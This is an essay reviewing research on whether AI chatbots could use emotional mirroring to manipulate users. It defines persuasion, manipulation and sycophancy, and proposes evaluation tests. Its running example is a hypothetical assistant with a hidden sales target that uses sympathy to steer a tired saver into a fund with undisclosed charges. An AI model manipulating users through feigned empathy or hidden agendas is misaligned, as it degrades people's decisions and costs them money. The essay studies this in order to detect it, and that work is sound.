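# Emotional mirroring as a means of manipulation by AI models

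## What emotional mirroring and manipulation mean

Emotional mirroring means reflecting another person's expressed feeling back to them in words, tone or facial expression. A friend does this by wincing at bad news, and a chatbot does it by answering a complaint about a sleepless night with "that sounds exhausting". Many people now take worries about money, health and relationships to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People who feel understood may trust the speaker more and check their claims less. If so, a model pursuing its own goals, or those of the company that runs it, could use mirroring to steer people.

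Suppose a user with £40,000 in a savings account asks an assistant whether to move the money. The news is full of talk of a crash, and they have slept badly all week. A neutral reply explains that the decision depends on how soon they will need the money, whether deposit insurance covers the account, and what the alternatives cost. An honest mirroring reply opens with "It sounds as though this has been weighing on you all week" and then gives the same facts. A steering reply opens with the same sentence, but the company behind the assistant earns commission on a fund and has told the assistant to sell it. The reply then says that the user has carried this alone for long enough, that people who move to the fund often feel relieved, and that the transfer takes two minutes. It discloses the fund's yearly charge of 2 per cent, £800 on this sum, only in a linked document.

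The honest reply and the steering reply open with the same sentence, so nobody could tell them apart from that sentence alone. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) gives a similar pair of replies to a user who tells a chatbot that they feel alone and have no one to talk to. A model with a hidden incentive to increase dependence might answer "I can be the one place you come to", while a model with a prosocial incentive might offer support that leaves the user's independence intact. Sales and dependence are both hidden goals, which are outcomes the model is working towards that the user hasn't been told about.

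### Neighbouring ideas

A text chatbot has no face or posture, so it can mirror emotions only through verbal attunement, which is language that names, validates and responds to what a person seems to feel. Psychologists have mostly studied other things with similar names, and their findings do not necessarily apply to verbal attunement.

Behavioural mimicry is the copying of another person's posture, gestures, movements or wording, usually without either person noticing. The standard examples are foot-tapping and face-touching. Hess and Fischer (2013) argue in *Emotional Mimicry as Social Regulation* that copying an emotion is different, because an emotional expression carries meaning and a tapping foot mostly does not. An onlooker can infer from a frown how the frowning person sees the situation and what they may do next. Hess and Fischer reviewed 40 published studies of emotional mimicry,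 most of which measured activity in people's facial muscles as they looked at photographs or videos of faces. People smiled at smiles and frowned at frowns, but there was little sign that they copied the movements specific to each emotion. Of eight studies that looked for mimicry of fear, only one tied it to the muscle that lifts the eyebrows, though most had not measured the muscles needed to test this. Hess and Fischer conclude that people respond to what they take an emotion to mean in its context. Attunement in text has to work that way, since the model can only infer worry from what the user has typed. Experiments in which someone copies a stranger's foot-tapping are therefore at best indirect evidence about chatbots.

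Emotional contagion is "catching" a feeling. Hatfield, Forbes and Rapson (2013) describe it as subtle and largely automatic, and connect it with people's habit of matching the faces, voices and postures around them. Unlike mirroring, contagion happens only if someone ends up with the feeling. In a chat, that person would be the user, and a reply that dwells on the crash could leave them more frightened than before.

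Empathy is harder to define. Cuff, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Empathy*, collected 43 definitions of it. The most important distinction for chatbots is between cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what another person feels, and affective empathy, the experience of an emotion in response. Cuff and colleagues cite research in which autistic people often had difficulty with cognitive empathy but average affective empathy, while psychopathic individuals showed the opposite pattern. A person can therefore understand a feeling accurately without sharing it. The philosopher Max Scheler had a term, "mimpathy" in English, for imitating another's emotions without experiencing them. Emotional mirroring concerns what a speaker expresses, so a transcript is enough to show that it occurred, without settling the separate dispute over whether machine empathy is deceptive in itself.

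The closest human practice is reflective listening, in which a therapist says back what the client seems to feel and the client can correct it. Carl Rogers, the psychotherapist most associated with this practice, described empathy as "entering the private perceptual world of the other". Cuff and colleagues add that even the best therapist's reading is shaped by the therapist's own perspective, which is a good reason to offer it as a guess. A chatbot can use exactly the same words as a therapist, but the therapist reflects the feeling for the client's benefit, and the client knows this.

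Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or of the user's interests. It differs from mirroring in that it echoes the user's opinion rather than their feeling. An assistant that says "You sound frightened of a crash" is mirroring, while "You're right, a crash is coming" is sycophantic if the assistant has no grounds for it. A reply can do either without the other. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how its Claude models should behave, gives an example of honest mirroring. Someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done anything differently. Claude could point out that hindsight brings a clarity the owner did not have at the time, and that their grief reflects how much they cared, without claiming that nothing could have been done.

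### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

The vocabulary that much of the work on AI models now uses comes from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a paper written largely at Google DeepMind. Persuasion, in their usage, is the umbrella term for influence that shapes a belief or action and that a person could in theory resist. It has two forms:

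- Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.
- Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

Deception, which means instilling false beliefs, is a type of manipulation. Coercion is not a form of persuasion, because it relies on "irresistible incentives" such as a threat of bodily harm, and it is done openly. The assistant would be deceiving the saver if it said that deposit insurance covered the fund when it did not. It would be coercing the saver, or close to it, if it could freeze the account until the money moved. Real conversations mix these forms of influence, as in El-Sayed and colleagues' example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

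The steering reply contains no false statement, so if it is manipulative, something else must make it so. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes manipulation as trying to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from their ideal condition. On this account, beliefs should be true and attention should go to the relevant ones, desires should follow what a person thinks they have most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. In one of Noggle's cases, Jill is anxious about layoffs at work. Jack reminds her of them while the couple are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, because an anxious Jill is easier to bully into agreeing. The layoffs may be real, but they have no bearing on the holidays. The steering reply does something similar with the saver's bad week. The saver's exhaustion is real, but it is no evidence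 that the fund is worth £800 a year.

This does not make every appeal to feeling manipulative, and philosophers disagree about which ones are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Noggle revised in 2026, reviews the main definitions and finds problems with each. One is that manipulation bypasses reason. Read literally, this covers little besides subliminal advertising, but a looser reading would include dressing up for a job interview. Another is that manipulation is hidden influence, which leaves out nagging and guilt trips because they are obvious. Some writers reply that only the intention has to be hidden, since people who don't know what someone wants from them may see no reason to be on guard. This version fits a chatbot with an undisclosed sales target well, but it still leaves out a nagging teenager whose intention is plain.

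Other accounts define manipulation as trickery, which means causing someone to have a faulty belief or emotion. Charm is hard to classify on these accounts, which matters here because warm mirroring looks a lot like charm. If a saver comes to like an AI assistant and buys a fund partly to please it, it is not obvious that anyone has tricked them.

Most of these accounts describe manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning instead of giving them reasons. This definition is loose, but it is usable with a test for emotional cases, which Anthropic supplies. Its models may appeal to emotions only when the appeal is "accurate and relevant", and may not exploit psychological weaknesses or pursue hidden agendas. The honest reply passes because the user is worried, and worry is a fair reason to slow down before moving £40,000. The steering reply fails because its emotional appeal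 is irrelevant and serves a hidden agenda. Some cases will still be hard to judge because, as Noggle concedes, reasonable people often disagree about which emotion a situation calls for.

### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm that influence can cause. Process harm is damage to a person's decision-making when an influence bypasses or overrides their reasoning. Outcome harm occurs when the person ends up worse off. On their view, manipulation always involves process harm and rational persuasion never does, but either can cause outcome harm. For example, a system might give someone good arguments for a healthier diet, and the person might then develop an eating disorder.

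So the saver could buy the fund because of the steering reply, watch it double, and still have suffered a process harm. If they had read the honest reply, chosen carefully and lost money, nobody would have manipulated them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a case that counts against the view that manipulation is harmless when it leaves its target better off. A man uses a manipulative tactic to keep a friend from going back to an abusive partner, whom she has already decided to leave. Most people would probably forgive him, but it still seems that another way would have been better.

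The distinction also determines what an evaluator measures. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) uses propensity, how often a model produces manipulative cues, as a proxy for process harm, and efficacy, how much people's beliefs or actions change, as a proxy for outcome harm. In its trials, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. Efficacy is an imperfect proxy because good arguments can change people's minds as well as manipulation can, and the change may benefit them. The European Union's AI Act draws the boundary differently, banning manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

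### The claim in five links

El-Sayed and colleagues also sort the mechanisms by which an AI system might persuade into six groups: trust and rapport, anthropomorphism (seeming human), personalisation, deception and lack of transparency, manipulative strategies such as gaslighting and threats, and changes to how a choice is presented. They list "mimicry/mirroring" under trust and rapport, with politeness, flattery and sycophancy. Emotional mirroring by chatbots spans several of their entries, because simulated empathy comes under "relational statements" and adjusting to a user's mood comes under personalisation. They place trust and rapport in the middle band for risk of harm, below deception and manipulative strategies, reasoning that rapport makes people more receptive to good arguments as well as bad ones.

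The listing is a reason to look at mirroring, but it is weak evidence. The paper cites only one study on mirroring itself, in which people enjoyed an interaction more when the system mimicked them, and infers from this that mirroring increases trust. Several more steps separate enjoying a conversation from losing money because of it. The full claim, that a model could use emotional mirroring to manipulate people, depends on five steps, and each can fail.

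1. The model mirrors the user's feelings. It might instead stay flat, or misread what the user feels.
2. Mirroring raises trust. Users might find sympathy from a machine hollow, or like the assistant without relying on it any more than before.
3. Trust lowers scrutiny, the checking a person does before accepting a claim or request. The saver might trust the assistant and still open the document with the charges in it.
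4. Lower scrutiny leads to a choice against the user's interest. Advice that nobody checks can still be good advice, and a user who checks nothing may also do nothing.
5. The model mirrors because doing so serves its goal. It might just as well mirror everybody, whatever it stands to gain.

The choice in the fourth link only requires compliance, which means doing what another party asks, whether or not one's beliefs have changed. A tired user might move the money just to end the discussion. The last link is also independent of the rest. Mirroring could lead people into bad decisions even if it served no goal, and strategic mirroring could fail to persuade anyone.

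Developers first train a language model to predict text. Then, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, they have people compare or rate its answers and adjust the model to make the kinds of answer people preferred more likely. If the raters like replies that sound understanding, the model will produce more of them, and it doesn't need any further aim to do so. A model pursues a goal only if its outputs change with circumstances in whatever way makes a certain outcome more likely. The goal might come from a company's instructions, as in the savings example, or it might have formed during training without anyone choosing it.

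It is unsettled whether a system without human-like intentions can manipulate people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several answers, including that manipulation needs no intention, that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, and that the fault lies with designers who took too little care. DeepMind's two papers also differ. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative outputs by their likely effect on the user, while Akbulut and colleagues write of "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason.

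An evaluator can make some progress without settling that question by checking for strategic empathy, which is empathic expression whose amount, timing or target depends on what the speaker gains from it. An assistant using it to sell the fund would be warm with savers who respond to warmth and brisk with those who prefer briskness, and would express less sympathy once they had transferred the money.

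## Why mirroring could buy trust and why a model might use it

Strategic empathy works only if people respond to it. Several psychological theories predict that they will, but psychologists developed these theories for interactions between people, and each needs some adjustment before it applies to a chatbot.

### Why people might trust someone who mirrors them

People tend to like those who copy their gestures and expressions. In *The Functionality of Spontaneous Mimicry and Its Influences on Affiliation*, Kavanagh and Winkielman (2016) argue that mimicry is mainly a way of learning, since it is hard to see why people would keep falling for it if it were only a trick for winning favour. By copying others, a person picks up accents, mannerisms and emotional reactions, mostly without noticing, and so cannot easily reject them later. Copying the wrong people leaves the mimic with bad habits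 and the marks of the wrong group, so people copy selectively. When someone copies you, it is therefore credible evidence that they think you worth learning from and want to share your attitudes.

A chatbot can echo a saver's fear of a crash without any risk of becoming a fearful investor. Kavanagh and Winkielman accept that once people reward mimicry with friendship, others have a reason to fake it. They suggest that people protect themselves by noticing how much others mimic them, when, and how precisely. Very exact copying, or more copying than one expects from a stranger, arouses suspicion because it looks deliberate. Text offers few of these cues. A reply that repeated the saver's words might seem odd, but "this has been weighing on you" is a loose paraphrase, and people can't judge a reply's sincerity by its speed.

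Mirroring may also affect what people believe about a speaker's motives. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something important to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. They trace it to three judgments about the other party:

- Ability is skill in the matter at hand.
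- Integrity is adherence to principles the trusting person finds acceptable.
- Benevolence is a wish to do the trusting person good, "aside from an egocentric profit motive".

Mirroring bears most directly on benevolence. A sympathetic sentence suggests to the saver that the assistant cares what happens to them, though it isn't evidence that the assistant understands funds. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when people have little evidence of benevolence, and that benevolence matters more as the two parties deal with each other. If so, mirroring should gain more trust from someone who has talked to the same chatbot for months than from someone with a single question about savings. Mirroring shouldn't be enough on its own, because a serious doubt about ability, benevolence or integrity can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example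 of a well-meaning mentor who doesn't know how the company works and can damage an employee's career.

The three-part account has some support among employees. *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999), a 14-month field study, found that a more acceptable appraisal system raised trust in top management, and that judgments of ability, benevolence and integrity mediated this effect. But the study did not test mirroring, and the 1995 definition covers only parties that people perceive "to act and react with volition". Users may differ on whether they see a chatbot that way.

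### Liking as a shortcut

A saver who likes the assistant might also accept its advice without weighing the reasons for it. The standard explanation is the elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo set out in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). "Elaboration" is their word for careful thought about the arguments in a message. People who do this take the central route to a new opinion, while people who are unable or unwilling to do it take the peripheral route and rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker is attractive or an expert. Liking the speaker can serve as a cue too, through the rule "People agree with people they like." *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper about exposing manipulation by language models, lists emotional framing among the influences that can work through such cues.

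People rely more on cues when they are less motivated or less able to weigh arguments. Motivation rises with the importance of being right, so a decision about £40,000 ought to get more thought than a choice of toothpaste. But Petty and Cacioppo note that even a highly motivated person may have to fall back on cues if they are distracted or lack the knowledge to judge a message. A saver who has slept badly all week and has never bought a fund is in roughly that position.

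This supports the third link, that trust lowers scrutiny, less than it first appears to. The model predicts that liking will sway people who are already thinking little, but not whether liking makes them think less. In Petty and Cacioppo's account, a single variable can act as a cue or an argument, or change how much people think and in which direction. Warmth could lead the saver to skip the document listing the charges or to read it favourably, but it could also calm them enough to read it properly.

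They also hold that opinions formed by the peripheral route fade sooner and predict behaviour less well. That would limit the damage if the assistant had to keep the saver convinced for years, but it protects the saver less if the transfer takes two minutes.

### When a signal is worth believing

Kavanagh and Winkielman's point about cost is an instance of signalling theory, which deals with how people infer hidden qualities from visible acts. An act is evidence of sincerity only if sincere people perform it more often than insincere people do, usually because it costs the insincere more.

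Suppose that a user gives a probability of 0.8 that an adviser is on their side. Sincere advisers mirror the user's feelings 90 per cent of the time. Self-serving human advisers do so only 45 per cent of the time, because faking concern takes effort. When an adviser mirrors, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives:

(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.45) = 0.72 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 0.89

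So the user is right to trust a human adviser somewhat more after a sympathetic reply. A language model, however, can produce a sympathetic sentence as easily as any other. If self-serving models also mirror 90 per cent of the time, the calculation becomes 0.72 ÷ 0.90, which is 0.8, the same as before the reply, so the user has no reason to trust the model more. The table shows the same calculations for 100 advisers, 80 of them sincere.

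| | Human advisers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere and mirrors | 72 | 72 |
| Self-serving and mirrors | 9 | 18 |
| Chance that one who mirrors is sincere | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Chance that one who does not mirror is sincere | 0.42 | 0.80 |

A user who applies the human rule to models will think that one in nine sympathetic models is self-serving, when the true figure is one in five. The bottom row shows the opposite mistake. A flat reply should lower trust in a human adviser to 0.42, but from these models it is no evidence either way, so the same user would be far too suspicious of an honest assistant that went straight to the facts.

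Repetition makes the error worse. If the user treats three sympathetic replies as three independent pieces of evidence, their trust rises to about 0.97 under the human rule, while the right figure for models is still 0.8. If honest models mirrored 50 per cent of the time and self-serving ones 90 per cent, a sympathetic reply should lower trust from 0.8 to about 0.69.

Of these invented figures, only the rates at which each kind of adviser mirrors affect the conclusion. The conclusion also assumes that users judge machines by the rule they use for people. Users who had fully adjusted to the difference would ignore a model's sympathy when deciding whether to trust it, so a self-serving model would gain no trust by offering it.

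### Faking and detection

Whether people adjust depends partly on how well detection keeps up with faking. Goodman, Caines and Foley (2023) simulated a contest between the two in *Shibboleth*. The title refers to a story in the Book of Judges, in which the Gileadites identified fleeing Ephraimites by asking them to say "shibboleth" and killed those who said "sibboleth". In the simulation, accents fall on a scale of ten, and outsiders try to imitate the genuine accent of one group. When an insider meets an outsider, the insider either accepts and helps them, which leaves the insider worse off, or rejects and punishes them. Individuals who do well are more likely to pass on their accents, and the simulation runs for up to 200 generations.

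A single setting, called B, controls both how far outsiders can shift their accents and how wide a range of accents insiders will accept. Goodman and colleagues linked the two because a mimic's success depends on how poorly listeners detect imitation. When B is 0, outsiders cannot imitate at all and insiders accept only their own accent. Higher values let outsiders imitate better and make insiders accept a wider range. Insiders also become less tolerant once more than half the population has an outsider's accent. Another setting determines the penalty for being fooled or caught.

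Detection mattered much more than cost. In the simplest version, with B at 0 and cost at 10, the odds that an insider accent would take over the population were 2.57 times the odds under random copying. Increasing the cost to 100 raised that figure only to 2.58. With the original settings, the figure rose to about 111 when each encounter also affected everyone in the two groups. Higher costs helped the insiders more clearly in a version where strict insiders took on a cost to correct lax ones. Some cost seemed necessary, since the effect of B was inconsistent when the cost was zero.

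The simulation doesn't include emotions or machines, so its result is at most suggestive for chatbots. Because B changes faking and detection together, the simulation can't show what happens when faking improves and detection doesn't, which is the worry about language models. It also includes corrections that chatbot users may lack. In most versions, insiders grow stricter once outsiders' accents are common, and in the last version, strict insiders correct those who have been fooled. A saver who pays £800 a year in charges may never find out that the sympathy was a sales technique, and so may never learn from the mistake.

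### Two routes to mirroring for gain

Training that rewards approval could lead a model to mirror people for gain without any plan to do so. El-Sayed and colleagues note that training on human feedback can give a model a general tendency to adapt to users' preferences, and that false confidence and positive feedback can come with it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) describes a similar process in web design, where a site owner lets software test several page designs and automatically install the most effective one. That design may include a manipulative trick, even though the owner wanted only more sales and never asked how the page got them. A company that trained a chatbot to increase sales or time spent, rather than ratings, could get manipulative mirroring in the same way.

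In the other route, the model expresses sympathy deliberately, because it has worked out that doing so would help it achieve a goal.

The two routes predict different behaviour. A habit learned from approval should depend on the user's mood, not on the model's current goal. The assistant would be equally sympathetic to a frightened saver whether it had been told to sell the fund, warn people off it or answer questions. It would stay sympathetic after the transfer, and probably even towards savers who found this irritating, unless the raters had included people like them.

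A model that mirrors deliberately should behave differently when its goal changes. Evaluators can check for this with a matched-goal test, which varies only the goal and keeps the user's messages the same. Such a model should also adapt to circumstances that its training never covered. For example, if it learned that a saver distrusts warm salespeople, it would become brisk. If researchers could read its written reasoning, they might find out why.

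The contrast is less clear if the training rewarded sales. The model might then learn to be warm with savers who respond to warmth and to stop once they had paid, because this had earned the most reward. That would be strategic empathy, even though the model would not need to plan anything during the conversation. To tell a habit from a plan, an evaluator would have to test the model in unfamiliar situations, where a learned habit should misfire and a model that plans should adapt. The saver loses the same £800 either way, but the remedy differs. Changing the training rewards ought to weaken a habit, but a model that plans could drop the sympathy and find another way to sell the fund.

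### Manipulation as careless influence

Many definitions of manipulation require an intention, so they fit deliberate mirroring better than a habit of mirroring learned from approval. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton et al., 2021) dropped that requirement and counted several forms of influence as manipulation. Klenk objects that such lists don't explain what the forms have in common and proposes a single test instead.

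*(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator chooses a method of getting someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether it reveals to them any reasons they have for doing so. Roughly, the manipulator would have chosen the method even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk's example is a meditation app whose reminders are manipulative if the designers would have sent them anyway to increase use of the app, but not if they chose reminders to show users that they have reason to meditate. Klenk later replaced "careless" with "indifferent" because the older word suggested someone lazy (Klenk, *Rethinking Manipulation*). A schemer may choose every word carefully and still be indifferent to whether the words help the other person see their own reasons.

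The steering reply clearly fails this test, since the assistant would have used any opening that sold the fund. The honest reply passes if the assistant mentions the saver's worry to show them a reason to slow down. But Klenk allows the test to apply to the function of an influence as well as to anyone's intention. If the assistant opens that way only because raters liked it, its warmth could therefore count as manipulative even when the advice that follows is sound.

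Klenk accepts that this definition of manipulation is broad. It covers much ordinary selling, as well as parents who get small children to do things without explaining why. In Klenk's view, manipulation is often permissible, so an evaluator who adopts the definition still has to work out which cases do harm. The definition is useful because it directs attention to why a model chose its words, which the words alone rarely reveal. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation.

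Klenk also denies that manipulation has to be hidden. An estate agent may bake cookies before a viewing to make a house smell like home, and buyers who know exactly what the agent is doing may still be swayed. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) instead combines Klenk's criterion of carelessness with the older requirement that the influence be hidden. A chatbot that made its influence plain to users could still be manipulating them under Klenk's definition, but not under the paper's.

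### Is machine empathy always deceptive?

El-Sayed and colleagues argue that AI systems cannot have emotions or bonds, so a system that builds rapport by seeming to have them always risks deceiving people. A stronger version of the argument is that every sympathetic reply misleads, because sympathetic words express a feeling and the machine has none.

One reply is that users know they are talking to a machine. This has some force, because a person who believes that chatbots feel nothing has not been misled about feelings. But that person may still believe that the assistant is on their side. Knowing about an influence also does not always remove its effect. Home buyers can know why a house smells of cookies and still be swayed by the smell. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that relying on people's awareness shifts the burden from the manipulator to the victim.

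Another reply is that human professionals use empathy as a technique. A nurse at the end of a long shift may tell a patient "that sounds frightening" while feeling little, and few people would call this deceit. The nurse has understood the patient, which is cognitive empathy, and the words convey that understanding. A defender of the argument can answer that the nurse is at least capable of caring, has professional duties, and is accountable for neglecting them. This is a good answer, but duties and accountability are not feelings. If they make the nurse's sympathy honest, the machine's lack of feeling cannot be the whole problem.

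Whether a sympathetic sentence is deceptive also depends on what it claims. If the assistant says "It sounds as though this has been weighing on you all week", it is making a claim about the saver, and the truth of that claim doesn't depend on what the assistant feels. "I've been worrying about you all day" is a claim about the assistant, and is false if the assistant has done nothing since the last message. So even if AI systems feel nothing, only some of their expressions of empathy are deceptive for that reason.

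The saver's more expensive mistake concerns benevolence, as Mayer and colleagues define it. A human salesperson might feel real sympathy for the saver and sell them the fund anyway, and the saver would still be wrong about whose interests the salesperson was serving.

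## Experiments on people who are mimicked: liking, trust and compliance

Since the late 1990s, psychologists have tested mirroring by having one person copy another and recording how the person being copied responds. In most of these experiments the mimic copies posture or gestures, and in some the mimic copies words. They are the main human evidence for the second link, that mirroring raises trust. A few also measured whether people did what the mimic wanted.

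### The founding experiments

Chartrand and Bargh (1999), in *The chameleon effect*, first showed that people unintentionally copy a stranger's movements while working on a task together. They then tested how people respond to being copied. Seventy-two psychology students each took turns describing photographs with a confederate, one of four women who posed as participants but worked for the researchers. The confederate copied the posture and movements of 37 students. With the other 35, she sat upright and relaxed, with her palms on the desk and her feet flat on the floor. The mimicked students liked her more and thought the conversation had gone more smoothly. The difference in liking was 0.56 standard deviations, so the average mimicked student liked the confederate more than about 71 per cent of the other students did.

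How much people copy others depends partly on what they want. Lakin and Chartrand (2003), in *Using nonconscious behavioral mimicry to create affiliation and rapport*, found that participants with a goal of getting on well with a partner copied the partner more, without being aware of it. People who had just failed to get on with someone also copied their next partner more than people who had not failed. Like strategic empathy, human mimicry can therefore vary with what the mimic might gain, even when it is unplanned.

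Other researchers tested whether people who are mimicked also give more money. In *Mimicry for money*, van Baaren and colleagues (2003) had a waitress repeat the order word for word to half her customers and say something friendly to the rest, such as "Coming right up!" Her average tip almost doubled when she repeated the order, to nearly 3 guilders, or about $1.20, according to Loose Wire Blog's *Copy the customer, get a bigger tip* (2003). Dutch restaurants already add a service charge, so a tip is a fairly good sign that the customer was pleased. In a later paper, van Baaren reports that exact repetition also earned more than paraphrasing the order or writing it down in front of the customer, so the extra money was apparently not just a reward for having understood the order.

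It is less clear that the diners trusted the waitress more. *Copycat waitresses get bigger tips* (Whitfield, 2003), in *Nature*, reported that mimicked diners were more generous to other people as well as to staff, so they may simply have been in a better mood.

### Copying in negotiations

Negotiation is closer than tipping to the position of a saver and an assistant with a sales target, because a tip is a gift, whereas negotiators want partly opposite things. *The chameleon effect in customer relationship management* (Kulesza, Dolinski and colleagues, 2023) reviews the main experiments. In the first, Maddux and colleagues (2008) had pairs of people negotiate a job offer, and in some pairs one person copied the other's mannerisms. The mimics got better results than negotiators in pairs without mimicry. The pairs' combined results also improved, but the people they copied gained nothing.

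Maddux and colleagues then had pairs negotiate the sale of a petrol station. The buyer could pay at most $500,000 and the seller could accept no less than $553,000, so they could not agree on price alone. But the seller was selling because of burnout and would need a job after a rest. If the buyer learned this, they could offer future work at the station in return for a lower price. When the buyer mimicked the seller, 10 of 15 pairs reached a deal, a higher rate than among pairs without mimicry.

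Mimicry seems to have helped people in these experiments find bargains that suited both sides. The experiments therefore don't support the fourth link, which requires a choice against the person's own interest. But the petrol station negotiation shows how that harm could happen. The seller had to admit to being exhausted and in a hurry to sell. The buyer could use this to solve a shared problem, but a buyer who wanted only the lowest price could have used it against the seller. A saver who tells an assistant about a week of bad sleep takes the same risk.

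Swaab and colleagues (2011) ran an online job negotiation where the recruiter copied the applicant's words either at the beginning or towards the end. Pairs did better when the copying came early, and a second experiment in another culture gave the same result. This doesn't fit well with Mayer and colleagues' theory that signs of benevolence matter more as a relationship develops, although one negotiation is a very short relationship. In a later experiment on copying words, negotiators again gained more with mimicry, and people felt more rapport when their partners copied their words.

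### Hotels, shops and a law firm

Some recent experiments involved real customers. Kulesza, Dolinski and colleagues ran two, at the complaints desk of a grocery shop and the reception of a three-star hotel. *Mimicry and law* (Kulesza, Muniak and colleagues, 2023) reports two more, with people consulting a lawyer for the first time. The law-firm counts in the table follow from the odds ratios and test statistics in that paper.

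| Setting | What staff copied | What staff said otherwise | Outcome | With copying | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery shop, 46 customers | Words and syntax | "Yes", "clear", "done" | Rating of the employee, 1 to 7 | 6.41 | 5.61 |
| Hotel, 120 guests | Words and syntax | "Yes", "clear", "done" | Rating of the employee, 1 to 7 | 5.99 | 4.03 |
| Law firm, 60 clients | Statements (also paraphrased) and tone of voice | "Okay" and similar | Client gives the lawyer power of attorney | About two-thirds | About one-third |
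| Law firm, 90 clients | The same | "Okay" and similar | The same | 17 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| | The same, plus gestures and posture | | | 21 of 30 | |

Nobody asked the customers in the shop and the hotel to do anything except fill in a questionnaire. In the mimicry group, if a customer said that a television had stopped working after a week, the clerk repeated the complaint almost word for word. These customers thought better of both the clerk and the company, and said they were more willing to come back. Kulesza, Dolinski and colleagues concede that what people say often fails to predict what they do.

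The law firm experiments are much better evidence of compliance, because granting power of attorney after a 30-minute meeting is a serious decision. Kulesza, Muniak and colleagues pooled the two experiments and estimate that copying a client's words multiplied the odds that the client agreed by 3.5. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 7.5, so the true effect could be modest or very large. In the second experiment, the difference between copying words alone and not copying was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.07).

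They conclude that mimicry is "solely responsible" for the difference, which is too strong. One lawyer saw all the clients in each experiment, knew which of them she was copying, and may have been friendlier to those clients in other ways. Her paraphrases also gave clients much better evidence than "okay" did that she had understood their case, which is a good reason to prefer a lawyer. Some clients may have been judging her ability sensibly rather than lowering their guard.

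In a beauty shop experiment, customers also spent more when the saleswoman mimicked them, averaging 101 zloty compared with 41 zloty when she did not. People testing an isotonic drink gave it better reviews if the interviewer copied their words and movements, even when they knew that the interviewer had a personal interest in the result. This suggests that telling users about a chatbot's sales target may not protect them.

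Mimicry may also work on people who start out unfriendly. In *The effect of non-verbal mimicry on evaluations* (Bretter, Unsworth and Robinson, 2024), an experimenter wore the jumper of either the students' own university or a local rival while he interviewed them. Students found him more likable when he copied their movements, whichever jumper he wore, apparently because he then seemed more like them. The paper also cites an experiment in which mimicked people were more willing to walk the mimic to a train station 15 minutes away.

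### Experiments in which mimicry did not help

The most thorough contrary result comes from a Vienna study, *Only empathy-related traits, not being mimicked or endorphin release, influence social closeness* (Rauchbauer, Jank and colleagues, 2023). In it, 180 women each took turns with a confederate describing pictures for 20 minutes. With some of the women, the confederate copied each change of posture after three to five seconds. With the others, she made a different movement after the same delay, such as crossing her legs when the woman leaned forward.

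Afterwards each woman watched a stick figure representing the confederate approach her own figure on a screen, and stopped it at a comfortable distance. She then rated her willingness to help the confederate on a 12-point scale. The experimenter paid her €10 in 50-cent coins and left her alone with a chance to donate some of it to Doctors Without Borders. Rauchbauer and colleagues also measured two empathic traits, concern for others and the habit of taking another person's perspective.

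They then compared statistical models by how probable each made the results. The women's willingness to help was about 62,000 times more probable under a model based on the two traits than under one based only on whether the confederate had copied them. For the other two measures, the comparison used a model based on one of the traits, and the ratio was 290 for donations and 6 for closeness to the confederate. Adding mimicry did not improve any of these trait models. Women who scored higher on perspective-taking also rated the confederate as more trustworthy.

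The ratios are so large partly because empathic people are much more willing to help, so they don't by themselves show that mimicry has no effect. In the comparison group, too, the confederate responded promptly whenever the woman moved, and Rauchbauer and colleagues accept that this may have been enough to create goodwill. If so, the goodwill comes mainly from having a partner who responds, and copying adds little.

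Other contrary findings are less informative. In *Experiences of mimicry in eating disorders*, which compared people with and without a history of these disorders, mimicked participants liked the confederate less. The paper gives a p value of 0.034, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.07 on the usual two-sided test, so the result could easily be chance. In *Association between nonverbal synchrony, alliance, and outcome in psychotherapy*, Jennissen, Huber and colleagues combined data from 13 trials to test whether synchrony between therapist and patient in movement, vocal pitch, bodily arousal or hormones was related to the quality of their working relationship or the success of the treatment. It had almost no correlation with either (r = 0.03). Therapists depend heavily on rapport, so a clearer link might be expected, but none of these measures captures what a therapist says about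 a patient's feelings.

### The control-condition problem

A confederate with instructions not to mimic has to do something else, and what she does instead affects the result. Casasanto, Casasanto and colleagues (2020), in *The Reverse Chameleon Effect*, give three reasons why the usual comparison probably exaggerates the benefits of mimicry:

- The confederate knows whether she is supposed to mimic, and may behave more warmly when she is.
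- People copy each other naturally, so someone who is suppressing the habit may come across as awkward.
- Ordinary conversation includes some copying, so a partner who does none at all is not a neutral baseline.

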